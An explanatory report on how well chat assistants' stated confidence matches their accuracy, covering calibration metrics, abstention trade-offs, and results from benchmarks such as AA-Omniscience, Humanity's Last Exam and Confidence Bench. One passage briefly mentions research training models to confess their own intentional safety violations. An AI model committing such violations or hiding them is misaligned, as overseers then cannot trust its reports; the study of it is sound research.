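# Can Chat Assistants Say How Sure They Are? The Technical Readiness of Stated Confidence

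## What a chat assistant's stated confidence is, and how it is scored

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, answers typed questions using a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its answers are sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones can read as fluently as the right ones. Stated confidence, which researchers also call verbalized confidence, is what an answer's wording conveys about how likely the answer is to be correct. It can be a percentage, a phrase such as "I think", or a statement with no qualifier.

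Suppose a visitor to Paris asks an assistant whether the Louvre opens on Tuesdays. The assistant could say that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, that it thinks so but the visitor should check, or that there is a 90% chance the museum is closed. All three replies give the same correct fact, but a visitor with one free day might act differently on each. An assistant that doesn't mention its confidence still conveys a level of confidence, since most readers will take the first reply as near certainty.

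### Token probability, agreement, statement, abstention

A model's "confidence" can mean at least four different things, and results about one often do not apply to the others.

Token probability is the probability a model assigns, as it writes, to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get lower products because they have more factors, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71. Chat users normally see neither number. Both measure how likely the wording is, which is not quite the chance that the claim is true. For example, "closed on Tuesdays" and "shut every Tuesday" make the same claim, but the model splits the probability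 between them.

The token score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five openly available models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

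Agreement across repeated samples can be measured without access to the model's internals. Assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the self-consistency score as the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If an assistant answers that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays in seven of ten attempts, the score is 0.7. Researchers often treat this score as the model's intrinsic confidence, a stand-in for its own uncertainty. Scoring ten attempts takes ten answers' worth of computing, and a model can repeat the same mistake in all ten.

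Stated confidence is text that the assistant writes along with its answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write probabilities such as "61%" beside its answers. Others then got models to produce numbers, or phrases such as "highly likely", by prompting alone. In a hybrid method, which *Not One Belief* (2026) calls P(True), the researcher asks the model whether its proposed answer is true, then reads the token probability of the word "True".

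Abstention is declining to answer, as in "I don't know", which reduces confidence to a yes or a no. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared predictors of abstention in four models. Using both a ten-level stated rating and a score derived from token probabilities predicted abstention better than using either alone, even though the stated rating predicted accuracy less well. So the two do not measure the same underlying quantity, at least in those models.

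Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that stated confidence and abstention matter most in a consumer product, because the person using a chat assistant sees only the text. A model can have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, so evidence about token probabilities matters only to the extent that the assistant's wording reflects them.

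### Elicited and volunteered confidence

Most experiments on stated confidence study elicited confidence, which a model gives when asked how sure it is. This suits research because it gives a number for every answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and instructs them to return a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks for confidence from 0% to 100% in a follow-up question, and records the probability that the model assigns to each of the 101 possible replies.

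The visitor to Paris doesn't ask the assistant how confident it is, so any confidence the reply conveys is volunteered. A model can behave very differently when it is asked and when it is not. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested models from the second half of 2023 and found some marker of confidence or doubt in only 5% of their answers by default. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking outright for such markers raised it to 65%. Those models are now old and the percentages have probably changed, but the two situations are still different, and a widely used product has to work for people who will never write a special prompt.

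Developers also choose what an assistant volunteers about its confidence. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer requests them. From best to worst, the document ranks a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

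That order does not settle when to hedge. Hedging makes a right answer less useful and a wrong answer less harmful. If the loss and the benefit are equal, hedging is worthwhile only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. If the benefit is nine times the loss, hedging is worthwhile for any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. OpenAI leaves this to judgment and wants doubt expressed more explicitly as the stakes rise. The assistant can follow such a rule only if it has a decent estimate of its own chance of error, whether or not it states the number.

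OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target for its models' behavior, not a claim that they already meet it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision of the Spec in August 2026, which added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses a medical scan to show why calibration is useful. A doctor would treat a 0.1% chance of disease differently from a 30% chance, even though the patient is probably healthy in both cases.

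Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so measuring it takes many answers, each with a stated confidence and a verdict of right or wrong. If the assistant says with 90% confidence that the Louvre is closed, and it is, that one result doesn't show whether 90% was the right number.

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, then plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

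Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score skips the bins. It takes the stated probability p for each answer and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squared differences:

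Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and states 90% confidence in each. All ten fall into one bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.30. For the Brier score, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.33.

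If the model instead states 60% confidence in each of the same ten answers, its confidence matches its accuracy and the ECE is 0. The squared error is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one, averaging to a Brier score of 0.24. Both scores improve even though the answers are the same.

When six answers in ten are right and every answer carries the same confidence p, the Brier score is (p − 0.6)² + 0.24. The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. It is zero at p = 0.6 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, which accounts for the difference between 0.33 and 0.24. Because the score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.6, a model gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The remaining 0.24 is there because a uniform 60% doesn't help a reader tell the six right answers from the four wrong ones. That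 ability is called discrimination, and calibration alone does not guarantee it.

ECE has no such term, so a model can reach a perfect ECE by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose five answers have a stated confidence of 62% and are all right, while five have a stated confidence of 68% and only one is right. A single bin from 60% to 70% averages them to 65% confidence and 60% accuracy, for an ECE of 0.05. Bins five points wide separate the two groups, and the ECE rises to 0.43.

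The Brier score can also mislead, because it depends on how difficult the questions are. In Confidence Bench, where every question has four options, guessing blindly and stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. Lower scores are better, so this looks better than the 0.24 in the example above, even though the model there was right more than twice as often. Brier scores can be compared between models on the same questions, but hardly at all between different tests.

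### How developers make a chat model

The confidence an assistant expresses depends partly on its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents well but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks answers to tasks such as math problems or coding, and training reinforces the answers that pass.

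In their plain form, neither of these reward schemes directly rewards accurate confidence. A checker that awards one point for a correct result awards the same point whether the model stated 55% or 99% confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense go further and argue that post-training damages the reasonable calibration that base models show on multiple-choice questions.

### What a ready assistant would have to do

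An assistant is ready to express confidence to the general public if four conditions hold together.

A chat assistant's stated confidence must track its accuracy. This is calibration as defined above, applied to hedges as well as numbers. If answers with "I think" are wrong no more often than flat assertions, the phrase gives readers no reason to trust those answers less.

The confidence must also reflect the model's own uncertainty, a property called faithfulness. A model could learn to state 80% confidence on questions about museum opening hours and be right 80% of the time, even if that number were unrelated to whether it would give the same answer twice. Elicited numbers may be unfaithful in this way. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that theirs may partly reflect prompt framing or the following of instructions.

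Both properties must also hold in long and varied conversations. CSET regards good calibration as achievable in the laboratory but hard to carry over to different conditions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which argues that models should express doubt the way people do, reports that verbalized uncertainty is extremely variable and changes with conversational context and subject. In the multi-turn dialogues of *Not One Belief*, stated confidence changed mainly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it changed with the number of turns rather than the evidence. Long answers add another difficulty because a reply with a dozen claims has no single confidence level and may not be right or wrong as a whole.

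Users must also interpret the assistant's stated confidence as intended, since even a perfectly calibrated "probably" misleads anyone who takes it to mean "certainly". UC Irvine (2025), summarizing a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' output. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which is about designing signals of factual reliability for chatbots, cites earlier evidence that people's reactions to a hedge depend heavily on its exact phrasing.

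Several groups are pressing for default assistants to behave this way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result reported with a calibration score. Forethought's *Design Sketches* proposes broader tests, called "epistemic virtue evals", that would check assistants for bias, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some developers have already accepted the goal in principle. According to the blogger thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic's document setting out Claude's values counts being calibrated as part of honesty.

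The dispute is over whether the methods exist. Some hold that it is premature to press developers while the research problem remains unsolved. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reply that methods to measure calibration already exist and that the obstacle is adoption, but they limit this claim to tasks with checkable answers. They concede that researchers have yet to agree on what "confidence" and "correct" mean for open-ended text, and they observe that most modern applications of language models produce such text.

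## Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the previous section's example of ten answers, six right and four wrong, stating 60% for every answer gave a perfect ECE but no discrimination. Now suppose the model states 90% for each right answer and 10% for each wrong one. Accuracy is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, so confidence is off by ten points in both, and the ECE worsens from 0 to 0.10. But a reader who accepts only the 90% answers now accepts no wrong ones, and the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.01.

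### AUROC

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This area can be calculated by pairing every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs here. Each pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied, and 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the total score divided by 24.

If the model states 60% for every answer, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5, the same as chance. If it states 90% for the right answers and 10% for the wrong ones, the AUROC is 1. Now suppose it states 10% for one of the right answers and 90% for one of the wrong ones, with the rest unchanged. Fifteen pairs are in the correct order, eight are ties and one is reversed, so the AUROC is (15 + 4) ÷ 24, or 0.79. Even with this fairly good AUROC, one of the six answers at 90% is wrong, and no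 cutoff removes it without also removing the five right ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A model that states 52% for every right answer and 51% for every wrong one gets a perfect AUROC of 1, although its numbers are badly calibrated. Poor calibration of this kind is easy to fix, because a developer with enough graded answers can relabel 52% as "nearly certain" and 51% as "almost certainly wrong". Relabeling can't fix poor discrimination, because answers that had the same number before still have the same number afterwards.

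### What it costs to decline

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) build on this difference in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They consider how models without web search answer short factual questions with clear answers. They argue that developers have reduced errors mostly by training models that hold more facts, and much less by making models better at recognizing which facts they lack. They conjecture that recognizing missing facts is inherently hard. If so, a model can cut its errors only by declining to answer many questions, including some it would have got right, a loss they call a "utility tax".

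To measure how many right answers are lost when wrong ones are filtered out, the researchers simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew each answer's confidence score from one of two heavily overlapping distributions, a higher one for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers, chosen to resemble published confidence profiles of real models. They then recalibrated the scores until the calibration error was about 0.014, so that miscalibration could not explain the results. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was 0.71. Finally, they gradually raised a cutoff, discarded every answer below it, and counted the right and wrong answers that remained.

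Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher.

The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the model declined. Of every 100 questions, the simulated model answers about 36 correctly and 5 wrongly and declines the other 59, so roughly one in eight of the answers a user sees is wrong. Holding errors to 5% of the answers a user sees would require a cutoff so high that, with the two distributions in the paper, the model would keep fewer than 3% of its right answers. That figure depends heavily on the extreme top of the distributions, where a simulation is weak evidence about real models, but it does show that the stricter limit would lose more right answers than the 52% lost under the looser one.

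An AUROC of 0.71 falls within the range of published results. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They also report that Farquhar and colleagues (2024) averaged 0.79 over 30 pairings of model and task using semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. Savage and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on writing biographies.

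These numbers are useful, but they come from models that are now several generations old, and they mix different confidence signals, some of which a chat user can't see. AUROC also depends on the questions as well as the model. A test that mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones will produce a higher value than one where every question is hard. Two models with the same AUROC can also lose different shares of their right answers to meet the same error target, which is why Yona and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers kept against errors remaining.

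They also cite mathematical proofs that no model can verify every truth, and that a calibrated model must sometimes produce a false fact when nothing else it has learned implies the true one. Those results rule out perfection but don't show that an AUROC of 0.95 is impossible, so the conjecture depends on the measurements.

### How well models decline on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a newer test of this behavior, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. The original set has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them to say when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

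A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention or a partly right answer 0. The model's score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above 0.5. The prompt does not include these scoring rules.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three of 36 models scored above zero at launch. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8 and answered 36% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39%, but guessed more often. The test's "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, was 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus, 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. The launch announcement attributed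 Anthropic's lead to restraint and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

Scores have since risen substantially. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed GPT-6 Astra leading on the original questions with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, leaving the 3,000 listed in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. By early November, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard showed Gemini 4 Carbon leading on the harder set with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

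The published figures allow a rough split between more knowledge and better judgment about when to answer, because the score equals the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The table gives results per 100 questions. For most rows, the number of wrong answers is accuracy minus score. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the numbers of right and wrong answers are both calculated from its score and its 11% hallucination rate. Rounding may shift these numbers by a point or so.

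| Model | Leaderboard | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mar 2026 | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Nov 2026 (v1.1) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
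| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026 (v1.1) | 59 | 5 | 36 | 54 |

Anthropic's gains come from greater knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, right answers nearly doubled, from 36 to 67. Wrong answers fell only from 31 to 24, because fewer questions were left to get wrong. Among the questions it did not get right, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer about 73% of the time, against 48% for the older model. At the older model's rate, it would have scored about 51 instead of 43.

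Google's models made both kinds of progress, one after the other. Gemini 3 Pro topped the table in November 2025 with a hallucination rate of 88%, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its lead mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points above the previous best. Gemini 3.1 Pro then gained 17 points while its accuracy barely changed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) attributed that gain to a fall in the hallucination rate from 88% to 50%. On Artificial Analysis' March leaderboard, the newer model gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only one fewer right answer. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, removing the same proportion of errors would also have removed about a sixth of the right answers.

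A model that knows more is not necessarily better at judging its own answers. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' April leaderboard, 57%, but came third because it answered almost every question.

Gemini 4 Carbon is the most interesting case for the conjecture. It gets nine fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong. The trade-off still exists, and models still land at different points along it, but the share of right answers lost may be much lower than 52%. That share can't be computed exactly because the leaderboard does not show how many of the declined questions Carbon would have got right. Suppose it would have matched the leaderboard's best accuracy, 68%, if forced to answer everything. Then it withheld 9 of its 68 right answers, or 13%, to cut its wrong answers from 32 to 5. With "answered" and "declined" as the only two confidence levels, the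 pair count gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If it would have got 75% right, the loss is 21% and the AUROC about 0.8.

On either assumption, Carbon is near the top of the published range of 0.70 to 0.85, or slightly above it, and well short of 0.95. The published numbers look pessimistic for the best current model but about right as a warning about the others. These numbers also come from questions with one short answer, put to a model that had just been told to decline when unsure. Most chat users give no such instruction.

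### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that an unsure model should still answer and express its doubt in the wording, rather than decline more often. They would call only confident errors "hallucinations" and treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the user to check.

The simulated model would give the 41 answers above the cutoff without a hedge, 36 of them right and 5 wrong. It would hedge the other 59 instead of withholding them, and 39 of those, about two in three, are right. Users would then get all 75 right answers. A hedged answer is clearly better than "I don't know" for the visitor asking about the Louvre, who can check the museum's website in a minute.

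Twenty of the hedged answers are wrong, however, and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer. Whether 39 useful hints outweigh 20 misleading ones depends on how easily the user can check them and what happens if they don't. Hedging also does not correct the five confident errors. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge can remove them.

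Hedging doesn't add discrimination either. Within the group of 59, the user still can't tell the 39 from the 20. Yona and colleagues accept that a model gives no signal if it hedges everything equally. Hedging lets the user, who knows the stakes, decide whether to rely on an answer, but this helps only to the extent that the model hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

AA-Omniscience can't show whether this is worth doing, because it gives hedged answers no credit. Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions include a question about who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply says that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply is graded "not attempted" and scores zero, the same as a bare refusal. A developer tuning a model for this leaderboard has no reason to teach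 it to reply this way, though many users would prefer it.

### Do models internally represent which answers are true?

The more fundamental objection to the conjecture is that models may already contain the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers have not yet learned to extract it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. A good probe would let a developer decide when the assistant should answer, hedge or decline, without waiting for the model's own wording to improve.

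Yona and colleagues doubt that such a probe is possible for the whole range of obscure facts. They cite studies in which probes generalize poorly beyond their training data. They also point to "confident hallucinations", errors that a model produces with high internal confidence, so a probe may find no trace of doubt. Finally, they cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess to their own misbehavior. Yona and colleagues report that this worked for intentional safety violations but did not carry over to factual errors, and they infer that a model can't report an error it does not represent.

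The evidence doesn't fully support this inference, because failed transfer from one kind of confession to another could also mean that the training was too narrow. Yona and colleagues cite the probe work of Marks and Tegmark, and of Orgad and colleagues, both for poor generalization and for the view that better methods might extract the truth. These two uses are compatible, since a probe can separate true from false on one kind of question and fail on another. Researchers disagree about whether the failure comes from the probe or from the model.

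Yona and colleagues accept that models carry a readable signal of their own confidence, but deny that it tracks truth closely enough to remove errors without losing many right answers. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by almost half with hardly any loss of right ones. We would expect this if the earlier model already had usable information about its errors and did not act on it. But the newer model may also have known more and declined some questions it could have answered correctly, or it may have learned which topics are risky without learning which particular answers are wrong.

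Scoring the same model on the same questions with and without the option to decline would help to separate these explanations, because it would show which right answers the model withheld. The equivalent test for probes is to train them on some subjects and measure AUROC on obscure facts from others, where Yona and colleagues expect the signal to fail.

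## How accurate frontier models' stated confidence is

An assistant that either answers or declines shows only two levels of confidence. The measurements below use elicited confidence, which models state when asked. It is finer-grained but only weak evidence of the confidence an assistant volunteers. In 2026, some frontier models overstated their chances of success by 50 percentage points, while others slightly understated them. Sometimes the same model overstated its chances on one test and understated them on another.

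### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. Models give a final answer to each question and estimate their confidence in it. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard shows accuracy and a calibration error for most entries. This error is a variant of the ECE that squares each bin's gap before averaging, then takes the square root of the average. Large gaps therefore count more, and the result is never smaller than the ECE on the same bins.

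When Humanity's Last Exam came out, Scale Labs found calibration errors above 80 points in models that got fewer than 10% of the questions right. According to the encyclopedia article of the same name, the leading models had errors of 46 to 50 by February 2026. A May 2026 version of the article lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 38. In late November, the leaderboard's top entry had an error of 39 and its second entry had an error of 20.

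Much of this improvement comes from accuracy alone. If a model stated 85% confidence on every question, its calibration error would be 85 minus its accuracy. Each point of accuracy it gained would lower that error by a point, with no change in how it judged its own answers. Readers can check for this with the leaderboard figures. A model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by at most its calibration error, so adding its accuracy and calibration error gives the highest average confidence it could have stated.

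| Entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| Second entry, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 67 |
| Top entry, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 94 |

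Between Amazon's Nova Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, calibration error fell by 34 points and accuracy rose by 30, while the ceiling on average confidence hardly moved. A model's average confidence could be well below that ceiling if its gaps vary a lot from bin to bin. Still, the simplest reading is that most of these models stated roughly the same high confidence and the newer ones were right more often. The second entry in November is an exception. It was about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its average confidence was at most 67%.

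The way the organizers chose the questions also inflates the errors. A submitted question went forward to human reviewers only if several frontier models failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple choice. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Suppose one of the filtering models is perfectly calibrated, states 90% confidence on 1,000 candidate questions, and gets 900 right. The filter discards those 900. On the 100 that remain, the model states 90% and is always wrong, so it appears 90 points overconfident. The effect is strongest for the models that did the filtering, but later models probably show some of it because they share many of the same mistakes.

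Errors in the answer key also make models look more overconfident than they are. *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, a research organization, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's team partly replicated the finding. A model that states 95% confidence in a right answer looks badly overconfident if the key marks that answer wrong. The organizers have since been correcting a continually updated version, HLE-Rolling, but the figures above come from the original set. Its questions were selected to defeat models, so the typical calibration error on a chat user's questions is likely to be much smaller.

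### Confidence Bench

Confidence Bench, the test of 15 models described earlier, avoids that filter. Its first author wrote all 200 questions by hand and kept them private. Fifty are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty are calculations where one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer, and fifty ask for a specific word from a well-known book. The last fifty ask for details that no one could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

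ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 that a blind guesser gets by stating 25% every time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Nearly all its answers carried either about 25% confidence or between 80% and 100%, and the high group contained many errors.

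The two winners had calibration errors of 46 and 50 on Humanity's Last Exam in the same year. Claude Opus 4.6 was far too confident on that exam but slightly underconfident on Confidence Bench, across all four categories.

The human comparison comes from one volunteer with internet access, so it doesn't show how well people in general are calibrated. The volunteer answered all the questions in a single session, with one minute for each, and scored 0.105. The paper gives this person's overall accuracy as 70.5%, although the accuracies it lists for the four equal categories average 66%. Either way, the volunteer got fewer answers right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 82.7%, but made up for it by judging better which answers were right. Someone who stated their own overall accuracy as their confidence on every question would score 0.143 with Gemini's accuracy and about 0.21 with the volunteer's.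 Gemini's actual confidence improved on that by 28%, and the volunteer's by about half. Internet access probably helped the volunteer, since people know when they have just looked up an answer.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models that declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books, so part of those models' scores reflects copyright policy. The benchmark is small, with 50 questions per category, but it allows one clean comparison between reasoning settings of GPT-5, which scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. This suggests that some thinking before answering helps and that more adds little.

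### Forecasts about unsolved mathematics

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They told it to choose problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and to give a probability for each. From August 12 to September 1, 2026, the model worked on the problems using literature search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

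The researchers dropped 13 problems, eight because they already had solutions when the model made its forecasts and five because their statements were faulty or unclear. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, while its average forecast was 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time. Khaitan and colleagues checked the solutions with Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, although some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts without proving them.

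| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model picked its own problems, but picking them by forecast doesn't make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. If the model solved 60% of all the problems it rated at 60%, discarding every problem rated below 50% wouldn't change that rate. Selection does hide the low forecasts, where the model may have been calibrated or even too pessimistic, so the 51-point gap is not an estimate for open problems in general.

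The quota is a more serious concern. A model that could think of only 30 promising problems would still have had to list 70 more, and the instructions did not allow it to rate any of them below 50%. Such padding would collect just above 50%, where nearly half of the problems are. Even if every problem in that lowest band were padding, more than half of the calibration error would remain, because the band contributes 0.23 of the total 0.513. The other 45 problems had an average forecast of 70%, but the model solved seven of them (16%), a slightly larger gap than for the full set. Padding could have reached the higher bands too, but it is hard to see why a model would rate filler at 80%.

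So selection and the quota explain some of the result, but the model was still badly overconfident. Khaitan and colleagues observed that it repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. Its forecasts had some value for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, against 5 of the other 70. But there were only nine successes, and several were in linked groups that a single argument solved, so the ranking could easily look different in a repeat.

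The study also measured the model's predictions of success before it began work, which chat users rarely ask for. At the end, the model claimed no solution for the 75 problems that were still open, so its optimism did not lead it to claim false proofs of them. How sure it would have been of its finished answers is a separate question, and one that matters more for an assistant.

### An audit of document search

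*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) measured models' confidence in their finished answers. Sánchez wrote 41 questions about a fictional folder of financial and insurance documents and gave them to one leading model from each of six developers, three times per model. Each question required linking facts from several documents. The folder held only relevant files in the easier condition and also held many irrelevant ones in the harder condition. The models had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had used.

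Sánchez reports detailed results for two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He chose them as extremes, since GPT-5.6 Sol varied its confidence the least of the six models and Fable 5's confidence best distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. He also ran both on a simpler test of reading values from charts. The averages below for the document questions combine his figures for each confidence band, and the last row leaves out four Fable 5 answers that came without a number.

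| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, stated | GPT-5.6 Sol, right | Fable 5, stated | Fable 5, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Whole folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was about 98% on every task, though its accuracy varied by 18 points. It was heavily overconfident on the document questions and almost perfectly calibrated on the charts. Fable 5's average also stayed nearly constant, at around 90%, which was close to its accuracy on documents but too low for charts. Much of Fable 5's better calibration therefore came from its usual confidence being lower, which happened to suit this test.

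Fable 5 varied its confidence more from answer to answer. In the whole-folder condition, one of the six answers it gave with confidence below 60% was right, compared with 72 of the 81 it gave at 90% or more. Treating each confidence band as one level gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the latter only a little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

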